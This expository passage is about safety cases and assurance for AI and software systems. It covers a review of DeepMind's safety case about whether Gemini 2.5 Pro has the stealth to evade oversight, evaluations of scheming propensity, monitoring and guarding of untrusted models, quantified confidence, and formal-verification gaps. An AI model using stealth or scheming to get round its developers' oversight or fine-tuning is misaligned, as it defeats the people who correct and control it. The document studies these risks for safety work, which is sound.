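The reviewers then looked for a rebutting defeater. DeepMind had argued that a model would need stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, partly on the premise that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". The reviewers answered with two accidents, each caused by one bad change that passed ordinary controls without anyone needing exceptional stealth. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses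 in Britain alone at $2 billion or more. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

CrowdStrike is a strong counter-example to the premise as DeepMind wrote it. Knight Capital is a weaker one, since its loss was less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. DeepMind's oversight may be better than either company's, but to make that argument, the safety case would have to describe the oversight and offer evidence that it works. The reviewers found that it did neither in enough detail.

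DeepMind had named several defeaters, including the possibility that oversight of AI systems is weaker than oversight of people. It called them important but expected its safety case to hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had neither estimated the risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They say nobody can accept the residual risks of a safety case that still has unmitigated defeaters, though they allow a defeater to remain once someone has assessed, communicated and accepted the risk.

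Under this rule, the reviewers did not assess how much confidence the case deserved, because the defeaters were unresolved. A decision-maker would therefore learn that the argument was incomplete but not whether the model was slightly or extremely risky.

### What the review says about the method

Two reviewers also tried to weigh DeepMind's test results formally by estimating how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but conceded that its outputs were "not directly useful". The likelihoods were highly subjective, and the reviewers could not treat the overlapping tests as independent.

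In the end they used verbal grades. They judged that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They gave the same pair of grades for situational awareness. These grades are useful, and a careful reader can follow the reasons for them. But Assurance 2.0 relies on the weight of evidence to decide whether a claim passes a threshold, and the people applying it here could not produce a weight they trusted.

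The reviewers credit the structured method with revealing important concerns, but the evidence for this is limited. Bloomfield helped to invent Assurance 2.0 and to design the review, and no second team reviewed the same case by another method. The reviewers also report that many of the later findings were already evident on their first individual reading of the paper, although they had studied the method the week before. The structured work may have contributed more by turning these suspicions into specific objections that DeepMind could answer.

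The reviewers also could not establish whether DeepMind's safety case had supported a decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was exploratory research, and they held it to the standard for a deployment decision. They attributed its shortcomings to the state of the field, not to DeepMind in particular.

### Systems that nobody fully understands

For conventional software, a developer can at least see what it would take to leave no credible doubt. Engineers wrote the booking agent's permission filter and can trace how it reaches each decision. Doubts about it concern identifiable things that someone can investigate, such as the login service.

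The language model is different. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a safety case can only set out the reasons why a system is safe, so the system's designers must have built those reasons in. They warn that finding such reasons afterwards may be infeasible for systems that use AI, because these systems lack the structure and design that could supply them.

One such doubt is that the model might deceive patients in some circumstance that no tester has tried. Testers can rule out one circumstance after another, but the general doubt remains as long as nobody knows which features of a conversation affect the model's honesty. If the developer counts this doubt as credible, it may never finish testing. If it dismisses the doubt because nobody has given a concrete example, it can meet the standard just because it knows too little to object. The standard works well only when people understand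 a system enough to tell a serious possibility from a far-fetched one.

Every system has a milder form of this problem, because any list of hazards may be incomplete. As Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge, a safety case that divides its claim by hazard shows only that its authors know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe. This is good evidence of safety if they are engineers who understand how the system works, but much weaker evidence if they have only observed its behavior.

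More recent proposals for AI safety cases have the same difficulty. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, lists four claims that developers must be able to make confidently. The claims concern whether a model tends to subvert its developers, not whether it can. One is that strong evaluations "suggest" the model has no such tendency. Focusing on tendencies avoids the problem that abilities grow with each new model, but inferring the model's real tendencies from those evaluations is still inductive, and Assurance 2.0 would require the developer to explicitly address the doubts that remain.

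Bloomfield and Rushby's own answer, in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), is that engineers should treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and check or guard them from outside while they run. They call this aiming for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". The safety argument then depends mainly on the guard, which may be conventional software that engineers can understand and verify.

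This would work well for much of the booking agent's job. Restricting the database to the logged-in patient's record is one such guard. The website could also show each appointment directly from the hospital's calendar, so patients would not have to trust the agent's report of a change. The calendar could send any postponement of an urgent scan to a clerk for approval. The hospital would still not know whether the model is honest, but that would matter in far fewer cases.

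An outside guard helps only if the safety case establishes that it works. DeepMind's argument already relied on human oversight, and the reviewers complained that it did not specify what that oversight consisted of. The same objection applies to the hospital's clerk, who might approve hundreds of changes a day without reading them.

Some outputs are also hard to check. If a patient asks the agent whether to eat before a blood test, conventional software may be unable to tell whether the reply is right for that patient. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that correctness is difficult to specify for general-purpose agents, and that the checker may have to use AI. They want such a checker to differ from the system it monitors and to be demonstrably more reliable. But to demonstrate that, the developer would have to answer the same doubts about a second model. The hospital could instead have the website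 send medical questions to a nurse before the agent sees them, but the website would then need a dependable way to recognise them.

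## The view that the remainder needs a number

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case listed its unresolved doubts but did not estimate how much risk those doubts implied. People who want a number think they should have, because deciding whether to deploy a system means comparing the sizes of its risks and benefits. Without an estimate of whether a gap in the evidence might mean one leak a year or a thousand, the hospital can't weigh that gap against shorter telephone queues or tell which of two gaps to close first.

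Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argue that it is unreasonable to exempt software from numerical requirements when engineers apply them to the rest of a system. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that a figure for the software's reliability helps show that the whole system meets the ALARP principle. Ashmore accepts that such figures will not always be practical, so standards are unlikely to require them. A developer who only follows a standard may therefore miss chances to reduce risk.

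Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, describe how a numerical requirement helped at Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor that regulators licensed in the early 1990s. Its main protection system ran on software and was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. Engineers then reviewed the whole plant and found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because they could make a stronger claim for a simpler backup system built in hardware. The regulators accepted the weaker figure, and later tests supported it. Because the requirement was a number, the engineers could see how far the evidence fell short and make up the difference elsewhere in the plant.

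However, it was unclear how confident the assessors were in either figure, or how confident they needed to be. A study group later discussed a companion to ALARP, "as confident as reasonably practicable", but by 2011 nobody had adopted it. Anyone who quantifies a gap therefore needs one number for how often the system might fail and another for how likely that estimate is to be wrong.

### What a clean test run rules out

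The first number is easiest to obtain when a system has passed every test. Suppose the booking agent leaks data in a fraction p of conversations, and that each conversation is independent of the others. The chance that one conversation is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n conversations are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as p grows. To find the highest leak rate that a clean run leaves open at 95 percent confidence, the tester looks for the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5 percent chance of happening:

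(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 3,000 clean conversations the limit is 0.1 percent, which gives the earlier figure of about ten leaks a day.

That figure is an upper bound on the leak rate, not an estimate of it, and the agent may never leak. The 3,000 conversations show only that, if the agent leaked more often than one time in 1,000, at least 95 out of 100 tests of that size would have caught it. Any lower rate remains possible, so the hospital has to decide whether it could accept a rate close to one in 1,000.

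Higher confidence requires more tests. At 99 percent confidence the limit is about 4.6/n, and Bishop and colleagues calculate that a system must handle 4,602 demands without failure to support a claim of one failure in 1,000. These figures hold only if the oracle recognises every failure and the test cases occur with the same frequencies as in real use.

### Why testing runs out

The limit falls only in proportion to the number of tests, so a requirement ten times as strict needs ten times as many tests. Butler and Finelli apply this to aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a flight computer may have only a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, its average time to failure must be about 10 billion hours. Engineers running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for it to fail. With 10,000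 copies they would expect to wait 114 years for a failure, but such systems are so expensive that they can rarely test more than ten.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month in service, and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for the same requirement falls to 16 days. The booking agent is more like these systems than like a flight computer, because its developer can run thousands of copies at once. Running the 11 million clean conversations that the hospital's limit requires may therefore be feasible.

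Someone would still have to decide whether each conversation was clean. Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it. If a clerk needed one minute per transcript, 11 million transcripts would take about a century of full-time work. An automated oracle would be faster, but the result would be only as good as the oracle, and the developer's current one misses phone numbers.

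If the agent leaks once and the developer retrains it, the earlier clean conversations count for much less as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. The only direct way to gain confidence in the repaired system is to run it for a long time without failure.

A developer might hope to avoid so much testing by combining two safeguards, but their failure rates can be multiplied only if they fail independently. If the agent leaks in one conversation in 1,000, and a second model that screens its replies independently misses one leak in 1,000, then one conversation in a million leaks. The hospital would still expect three or four leaks a year. Butler and Finelli recount an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. The versions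 failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make the next one fail. At the hospital, a patient with a twin might well confuse both the agent and the screening model.

Littlewood and Strigini also put the problem in terms of what an observer should expect next. They use Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief and revises it as evidence arrives. For an observer who begins in complete ignorance and has watched a system run without failure for a period t₀, the chance that it will survive a further period t is:

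P(no failure during t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half. After 3,000 clean conversations, such an observer would give even odds that the next 3,000, less than a day's use, will also be clean, and would put the chance of a year without a leak at about one in 1,200.

An observer could be more optimistic with a very strong reason to trust the agent from the start. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but the engineers can test it for only 1,000. They can conclude that it meets the requirement only if they more or less believed so before testing. A developer's record is of limited help. If all n of its previous products met their targets, an observer who began in ignorance should put the chance that the next one will at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is five in six after four successes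 out of four. This estimate also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

### Adding doubt to the failure rate

The second number, the chance that the estimate is wrong, can matter more than the first. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who will state only one belief, that the failure rate is no higher than y, with a remaining doubt of x. The expert does not say what the rate would be if that belief were wrong.

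To be safe, they assume the worst that is consistent with this belief. If the expert is right, which has probability 1 − x, the failure rate is exactly y. If the expert is wrong, the system fails every time. The chance of failure on the next use is therefore at most:

(1 − x) · y + x · 1 = x + y − xy

Suppose the hospital's safety officer is 95 percent sure that the agent leaks in no more than one conversation in 1,000. Then x is 0.05, y is 0.001 and the limit is 0.05095, or about 510 leaks a day. Almost all of that limit comes from the officer's doubt. If the developer ran ten times as many tests and brought y down to 0.0001, the limit would fall only from 0.05095 to 0.0501. Halving the officer's doubt instead would nearly halve the limit.

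Under the same formula, an expert who wants to use a rate of one failure in 1,000 in a wider safety case, as if it were certain, would need to be 99.91 percent sure that the true rate is below one in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues admit that this is too cautious for practical use. An agent that leaked in every conversation would have leaked in the first test, so the clean results should count as some evidence of a lower failure rate.

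### Letting the tests reduce the doubt

Bishop and colleagues therefore combine the expert's belief with the test results, an approach called conservative Bayesian inference. The expert again states one belief, for example 99 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.0005. Many probability distributions for the failure rate fit that statement. The method uses Bayes' theorem to update each one with the failure-free test results, then takes the highest resulting chance of failure.

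After some clean tests, the worst case is no longer a system that always fails. It is a system that fails just seldom enough to have slipped through. Bishop and colleagues calculate how quickly this helps when the expert's claim is a rate of 0.0005:

| Clean uses seen | Worst-case chance of failure, expert 90% confident | Worst-case chance of failure, expert 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.0105 |
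| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.00085 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0.00057 |
| 1,000 | 0.00054 | 0.00050 |

Fifty uses without a failure remove most of what the expert's doubt added to the result. More testing can confirm the original claim, but no amount can bring the result below 0.0005, because the expert never expressed a belief in anything lower.

For simple systems, the limit can keep falling if the expert also gives some probability that the system has no faults. An expert who was 95 percent confident in the claim, and gave the system an even chance of being perfect, could accept a rate of about 0.00024 after 500 clean uses. Bishop and colleagues think an expert might reasonably believe in perfection when a program does something simple and engineers have formally verified it. That describes the booking agent's permission filter fairly well, but not the language model.

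For this method to show that the language model meets the hospital's limit, the hospital would need a very strong belief in the model's safety before testing. Suppose the safety officer began 95 percent sure that the agent leaks in at most one conversation in ten million, which is well within the limit. After 3,000 clean conversations, the worst case would be about six leaks per million conversations. The tests would have cut the worst-case expected number of leaks in a year from more than 180,000 to 23, which is still far above one. It is also hard to see what would justify such a strong belief before testing.

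To make a claim about the whole year, the hospital can multiply the chance of a leak in one conversation by the number of conversations to get the expected number of leaks. It cannot use the same figure to calculate the chance of a year without leaks, because the worst case for one conversation is not the worst case for a year. Bishop and colleagues say that this chance needs a separate calculation.

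A more serious limitation is that clean tests reduce only some kinds of doubt. The method requires a perfect oracle and representative tests. Clean conversations reduce the safety officer's 5 percent doubt if the worry is that the agent might leak. But if the worry is that the oracle cannot recognise a leak, another thousand clean results would not reduce it, because the agent would pass whether it leaked or not. The pessimistic formula x + y − xy still applies to that part of the doubt until somebody checks the oracle.

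### Putting a number on a whole safety case

A leak rate covers only one claim. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in part of a larger argument about whether criminals could use an AI system for cyberattacks. They used Assurance 2.0 and expanded a published template into a hypothetical fragment. The fragment's main claim was that, if a new type of AI-enabled attack appeared, the developer would detect it and take the system offline within seven days.

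Three smaller claims supported this. Monitoring would detect every new attack within one day, staff would update the safety case within five days, and the developer would shut the system down within one more day. The researchers gave each claim two probabilities, one for how well the evidence supported it and one for whether the evidence was fit for that purpose. A seventh probability covered the assumption that the three steps would follow one another without delay.

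They then combined the seven figures in two ways. Multiplying them gives the right answer if the claims are independent. Adding up the doubts, as Bloomfield and Rushby do, gives a lower limit on confidence. With invented inputs of between 60 and 90 percent, multiplying gave an overall confidence of 17 percent. The doubts added up to more than 100 percent, so the second method gave zero.

For 95 percent confidence in the fragment, each of its seven parts would need about 99.3 percent confidence, by either method. One of those parts is a forecast that executives would switch off a profitable system within a day, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would make anyone that sure of it. A complete safety case would contain many more parts, and 95 percent might be too low for a severe hazard.

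The method also penalises thoroughness, because adding a necessary claim that everyone had overlooked lowers the total even though it improves the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to compensate by adjusting the results by hand. Barrett and colleagues note that this makes the final number more subjective.

Barrett and colleagues also looked for a better way to obtain the inputs. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds. In place of human experts, they used a panel of 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them roles such as economist or policy analyst. On 100 forecasting questions that had already been settled, the panel's probabilities matched the outcomes better than those of the human forecasters on the website Metaculus.

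The researchers then asked the panel about eight defeaters in the cyber template. The panel gave seven of them a 62 to 73 percent chance of being right, including the defeater that cyber risks may outpace monitoring. It gave the eighth, that models might scheme to get round fine-tuning, 19 percent. The researchers did not use these estimates in the seven-part calculation. When they repeated the exercise ten times, the answers varied by only a few percentage points, which they count in the method's favour. But 50 copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, even with different job titles, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

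### Doubts from outside the system

Bloomfield and Rushby's categories of residual doubt concern the reasoning and the evidence. Barrett and colleagues found some doubts hard to place and tentatively added a category called contextual doubt, which arises from outside events that affect safety but that the developer can't control. For example, if criminals started selling the passwords of the hospital's patients, the agent would become more dangerous even though nobody had changed it.

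Contextual doubts are particularly hard to quantify. The cyber template deals with unknown types of attack by monitoring for them after deployment. Monitoring may miss an attack because it is new, and Assurance 2.0 requires someone to assess the risk from this remaining doubt. The assessor must then estimate the likelihood and harm of an attack that nobody has yet imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more effort into resilience, so that the system's surroundings could withstand an attack that the monitoring missed. For the hospital, this might mean a quick way to restore cancelled appointments, which would help regardless of what caused the cancellations.

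### NASA's counter-examples

Other researchers had been proposing ways to calculate confidence in safety arguments since the 1990s. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve of them for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, which link probabilities in a diagram. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which separate disbelief in a claim from uncertainty about it. The twelfth used weighted averages.

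Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each technique's published example. They then altered the example, keeping its original weights and rules where they could, to see whether the technique would give an absurd answer. They found a counter-example for nine of the twelve techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could reproduce, and one had an unsuitable example.

In six techniques, good evidence about some hazards could hide bad evidence about another. In one test case, an argument about 21 hazards, one of them scored the evidence for safety at 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then supposed that the evidence for one hazard was very poor and cut that hazard's score from 0.8 to 0.05. The overall score fell only to 0.765. A hospital that relied on such a score might approve an agent that leaked constantly if it did twenty other things well.

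Three techniques gave different answers depending on how the author had divided up the hazards. When Graydon and Holloway described nineteen of the hazards as one, the score in the same example fell from 0.765 to 0.079, although the system and the evidence were the same.

Another technique's result barely changed when the list of hazards was likely to be incomplete. The calculated confidence in safety was 90 percent with 99.9 percent confidence in the list, and 86 percent with only 0.1 percent confidence in it. This failure matters to anyone who wants a number for what the evidence leaves out, because missing hazards are among the most dangerous gaps.

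The published evidence for the techniques was thin. Most proposals offered a single example with a plausible result. The best evidence included an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that one technique would make assessments more accurate. The experts had no record of its past performance to judge by. Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should rely on these techniques to decide whether to put a critical system into service until someone has validated them.

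### What defenders can answer

Defenders of these techniques could say that every method fails in some unusual cases and that theirs may still be accurate on the whole. Graydon and Holloway accept that possibility, but reply that showing it would take studies of typical analysts and typical arguments. Defenders could also say that decision-makers need some measure of confidence and have nothing better. The reply is that a number of unknown quality may be worse than a verbal judgement of unknown quality, because readers are more inclined to trust the number.

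Barrett and colleagues report a more specific defence from Bloomfield and Rushby, who calculate probabilities only after assessors have judged an argument sound, and do so conservatively. This does deal with hidden bad evidence. If confidence about one hazard drops to 5 percent, overall confidence cannot exceed 5 percent, whether they add the doubts or multiply the probabilities.

It handles the problem of how to divide up hazards less well. Suppose an expert has a 20 percent doubt about one broad hazard. If the author splits that hazard into nineteen narrow ones, the total doubt stays the same only if the expert also splits the 20 percent among them. An expert who considered each hazard separately and gave each a doubt of even 6 percent would bring the calculated confidence down to zero. Understating confidence is at least the safer error, but a developer could raise its score by describing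 its hazards more vaguely.

Graydon and Holloway propose three ways to test whether a technique measures anything. Different people who apply it to the same argument should get similar results. Different but acceptable arguments about the same system should score similarly. Over time, systems with high scores should have fewer accidents. The panel of language models does well on repeatability, but that is the easiest test to pass. Graydon and Holloway observe that a technique that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable.

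Practitioners seem to share these reservations. Barrett and colleagues cite a study in which Simon Diemert and two co-authors interviewed 19 people about how they gain confidence in safety cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

Barrett and colleagues still find the numbers useful for comparisons. In their fragment, resolving a doubt about whether monitoring detects attacks in time would raise overall confidence from 17 to 25 percent, while resolving a doubt about whether executives would obey the shutdown rule would raise it only to 20 percent. A reader can conclude that monitoring deserves attention first without believing any of these figures, although different invented inputs might change the order.

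They also suggest putting the probability inside the claim. A developer could claim that the chance of losses above a stated amount is no more than a stated percentage, and then argue for that figure. The hospital's limit of one leak a year is already a claim of this kind. It leads the developer to look for evidence about leaks, and for design changes that would reduce them, rather than for a general score of the file's quality.

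Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, would avoid using numbers to express confidence. They object that a number doesn't show how it was reached. A 90 percent based on years of data looks the same as a guessed 90 percent, and calculations treat the two identically. They would instead label each claim true, false or uncertain, and allow "true" or "false" only when the knowledge behind the label is strong or when someone can reliably control whether the claim holds. A remaining uncertainty generally makes the main claim uncertain too, and whoever is making the argument has to keep refining it.

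This prevents false precision, but it also removes the information a decision-maker needs to compare risks. The hospital's claim about leaks would be labeled uncertain while the agent could read every patient's record. If the developer restricted database access to the logged-in patient's record, but somebody still doubted the login service, the claim would keep the same label even though the change might have prevented nearly every leak.

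## The view that a proof can state its own remainder exactly

Program verification lets a developer describe what is unproven without putting a number on it. A proof about a program has the form "if these assumptions hold, the program meets this specification", where the specification is a precise statement of what the program should do. If harm occurs despite the proof, either an assumption was false or the specification did not rule out that harm. Supporters argue that a developer can write down the assumptions and the specification and give them to someone who can check them another way.

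A proof establishes A ⇒ S, where A is the set of assumptions and S is the specification. The hospital wants a broader claim, C, about leaks and delayed treatments. To get from the proof to C, somebody must also show that A is true and that S ⇒ C. For the booking agent's permission filter, S is the claim that the filter refuses every write outside the user's clinic. A includes the assumption that the login service has assigned the user to the right clinic. S does not imply C, because the agent can still move an urgent scan at the right clinic.

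A also includes the trusted base, meaning the hardware, software and assumptions that a proof relies on without proving. Developers can partly choose what goes into it. In a June presentation, Lean (2026) describes SampCert, a library that adds random noise to statistics to protect people's privacy. Its developers used their own extraction tool to turn their Lean code into a working product, so they have to trust that tool but not Lean's compiler.

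A small trusted base saves reviewers a lot of work. In *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) quote an explanation of the proofs about seL4, the core of an operating system. According to that explanation, the proof takes 7,500 lines of code "out of the equation", so reviewers can concentrate on the assumptions. But the proof applies only to a mathematical model, as with AWS's Cedar, and they stress that no proof can settle whether the real system behaves like that model.

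### Proofs that stop early

A model checker searches the states a program can reach for a violation of the specification. It often runs out of time or memory, and then it usually reports only that it failed. Beyer, Henzinger and colleagues (2011), in *Conditional Model Checking*, call this by far the most common result in practice. They propose that the tool always output a condition, Ψ, such that the program meets the specification as long as it stays in states where Ψ holds. If the tool verifies the whole program, Ψ is "true". If it stops partway, Ψ describes the part it verified, and everything outside Ψ remains unproven.

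One of their examples is a short program that takes one of two branches. Each `assert` is a check that must never fail:

```
if (p) {
    for (i = 0; i < 1000000; i++);
    assert(i >= 1000000);
} else {
    x = 5;  y = 6;  r = x * y;
    assert(r >= x);
}
```

One kind of analysis reasons about general facts, such as "i is at least 1,000,000". It can prove the check after the loop without counting to a million. But it cannot reason about multiplying two variables, so it cannot prove that r is at least x. A conventional tool would report failure and discard the work on the loop. The conditional tool outputs:

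(program is at the multiplication check) ⇒ (r ≥ x)

The program is therefore safe provided that r is at least x at that one point. Beyer and colleagues pass this condition to another analysis, which tracks the actual value of each variable. It calculates that r is 30 and x is 5, so the check holds. By itself, this second analysis would have had to step through the loop a million times and would probably have run out of time or memory. Together, the two analyses verify the whole program, which neither could do alone.

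Conditions can also make it quicker to find bugs. Beyer and colleagues ran an ordinary search for three minutes on each of six programs with known bugs, and it found none of them. When they set the tool to skip very long paths or paths that kept returning to the same place, it found all six, in 1.5 to 54 seconds. The tool checked less of each program, but the condition recorded what it skipped.

The method can expose assumptions that other tools leave unstated. Many of those tools treat a program's numbers as unlimited. On a real computer, numbers have a maximum, and a calculation that exceeds it overflows, producing a different value. A conditional tool can add "no overflow happens here" to its output wherever it relies on that assumption.

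However, a condition defines which cases are unproven without showing how many there are. *Model Checker Execution Reports* (2016) objects that a huge condition may correspond to very few real executions of the program, and a small one to very many. If the filter's proof held "except for users whose clinic number is above 500", the exception would be short and exact, but it might apply to no patients or to half of them, so the hospital would still need to count them.

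### Giving the assumptions to a tester

Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz (2012), in *Collaborative Verification and Testing with Explicit Assumptions*, independently developed a similar idea and used it to direct testing. They begin with a function that takes two non-zero numbers, each stored in an object. If the numbers have the same sign, the function reverses the sign of one of them. It then returns their product, which should always be negative.

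The function has two bugs. If the numbers are large enough, the multiplication can overflow and give a positive result. If somebody passes the same object twice, reversing the sign of one number reverses both, so their product is positive again. A popular checker that analyses code without running it reported no problem, because it assumes that neither situation occurs. An automatic tester found the bug with the repeated object but missed the overflow.

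Christakis and colleagues then wrote the checker's assumptions into the program and told the tester to look for any case that violates this statement:

(no overflow occurs and the objects are different) or (the product is negative)

A case can violate the statement only if an assumption fails and the result is wrong, so the tester concentrates on the cases the checker left out. This time it found both bugs, because it tries to reach every branch of a program and the written assumptions added new branches.

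The same information shows what no longer needs testing. Christakis and colleagues spent two hours trying to verify a list library of about 270 lines. The tester then needed 58 to 66 percent fewer tests, depending on which shortcuts the verifier took, because only three or four operations were not fully verified. The programs studied were small, and the saving is safe only if the verifier works correctly. They acknowledge that their method does not deal with bugs in the verifier.

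Once the developer has written down the filter's assumption that the login service assigns users to the right clinic, the hospital could have a tester check whether it fails for patients who have just moved or who attend two clinics.

### Assumptions that often fail

An analysis is sound if it accounts for everything a program might do. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues (2015) write in *In Defense of Soundiness* that every realistic whole-program analysis tool they know of deliberately falls short of this. Handling every feature of a programming language soundly usually makes the results too vague to use. In JavaScript, for example, `eval` runs text as code, so it could do almost anything. A practical analysis may treat `eval` as if it did nothing.

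Livshits and colleagues call an analysis "soundy" if it is mostly sound and its exceptions are specific and well identified. They accept such tools as useful but ask researchers to state the exceptions clearly, because many papers mention them only in passing.

They add that stating an exception is not enough. Readers learn very little from hearing that an analysis is sound except for two features if almost every real program uses those features. Very few large JavaScript programs, for example, avoid `eval` altogether. The researchers therefore want authors to measure how much their exceptions matter. This is hard, since the experts they polled could not name a reliable survey of how often C and C++ programs use dangerous features.

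The proof about the filter would have this weakness if it assumed that every patient attends only one clinic. The hospital could check that assumption against its records. If a fifth of its patients attended two clinics, the proof would not cover them, even if the developer had stated the assumption openly.

### What Lean lists automatically

Lean can produce part of the list of assumptions automatically. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom (a statement accepted without proof) that the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. According to the Lean manual, three standard axioms are harmless. If any step in the chain is unfinished, the list also includes `sorryAx`, named after `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. The command is worth running because Lean's editor shows blue check marks beside a theorem even when it relies on another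 theorem whose proof is unfinished.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) is a good example. Anthropic had announced a genuine Lean proof of the theorem that ran to 13 million lines, and the security company produced a fake one short enough to fit in a screenshot. It had found an operation on text for which Lean's logic gave one answer and Lean's compiled code gave another. Using both answers, it could prove that an empty piece of text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows. The editor showed its blue check marks, but `#print axioms` listed an extra axiom, which revealed that the proof relied on the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the disagreement within five days of the report.

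The manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. For high-risk cases, it recommends that a trusted person write the theorem statement separately. A tool called comparator then checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. The user must still trust Lean's logic, the program that checks proofs, comparator and the isolated environment it uses, and the person who wrote the statement.

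`#print axioms` also covers only part of A. The filter's developer might have built a mathematical model in which every request carries the correct clinic number. This assumption about the login service is part of a definition, so Lean does not list it as an axiom. The printout would show only the three harmless entries, and a hospital manager could easily conclude that the proof assumes nothing.

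### Proofs of too little

A valid proof with true assumptions can still establish much less than its readers believe. In the extreme case it is vacuous, meaning it holds only because no case satisfies its conditions. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual shows how a false assumption can be used to prove that 2 equals 5. A contradiction in a theorem's conditions has the same effect and is harder to notice.

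Suppose the filter's theorem covers "every request from a valid session", and the developer has accidentally defined a valid session as one that expires both before and after now. No session can meet that definition, so the theorem is true of any filter, including one that allows everything. `#print axioms` would not reveal the mistake. The developer could catch it by also proving that at least one ordinary request meets the theorem's conditions.

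ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes the part of a file decompression program that builds a table from a list of probabilities. Language models proved four properties of the table, such as that it has the right size. The theorem applies only when the program produces a table, so a program that never produced one would also satisfy it. The official format description supplies three sample tables, which the author uses as ordinary tests. If the program passes, it produces tables in at least those three cases, which the theorem does not guarantee.

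Other specifications are merely weak. lean-zip, a compression library written in Lean, has a theorem that compressing any data below one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This is valuable, but it would also be true of a library that left every file unchanged. The theorem also does not cover files that other programs created, which might be damaged or malicious.

Developers can look for such weaknesses with a mutation check. They deliberately alter the program and run the proof again. If the proof fails, the specification depends on whatever they changed. If it still succeeds, the specification may be missing something. For the booking agent, the developer could try several changes to the filter:

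- Remove the comparison between the user's clinic and the appointment's clinic. The proof should fail, and if it doesn't, it may be vacuous.
- Let cancellations through without checking them. If the proof still succeeds, the model probably does not count a cancellation as a write.
- Block every request. The proof will succeed, because such a filter never allows a write to another clinic. The developer would learn that the specification does not require the filter to let patients change their own appointments.

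Someone has to interpret each result, because some changes have no important effect. Mutation checks also start from the existing program, so no change to the filter would show the developer that nurses keep certain slots free for blood tests.

AI is shifting the work towards specifications. The seL4 team spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation. ImperialViolet reports that several language models can now prove strong properties of a small component in about 20 minutes, although the models had to change some of the code. The author expects this to become routine but is unsure whether it will work as well for larger systems. If proofs come to require little effort, developers can repeat them for many mutations, and most of the remaining effort will go into deciding what to prove.

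### Where the bugs turned up

If developers can state exactly what a proof leaves open, later bugs should fall within the gaps they stated. Bugs found in verified systems mostly fit this pattern, although some of the stated gaps were very broad and developers failed to state others.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is among the most candid lists of this kind. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of low-level code for Arm processors are correct, and they leave out about 1,200 lines that run when the system starts. They also assume that the hardware works as the model predicts, that the system manages the processor's caches correctly, and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. For one assumption about memory, the developers explain that the proof does not force them to consider every necessary condition, so readers "have to trust us".

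They even publish an assumption that they know to be false. The proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the model includes every channel through which information could travel, but the model omits timing, so an attacker might learn something from how long an operation takes. The proof remains valid for the channels in the model, and a reader who needs protection against timing attacks knows that the proof does not cover them.

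Bugs found later have largely been in areas on the list. The release notes for seL4 14.0.0 describe a defect that had broken the isolation between parts of a system since version 4.0.0, but only in unverified configurations. A July release fixed a possible crash during cache maintenance, which is on the list (seL4, 2026). Engineers found some of the other issues in that release when they extended the proofs to new configurations. For version 17.0.0, the developers audited code that the proofs do not cover, and they thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues they fixed.

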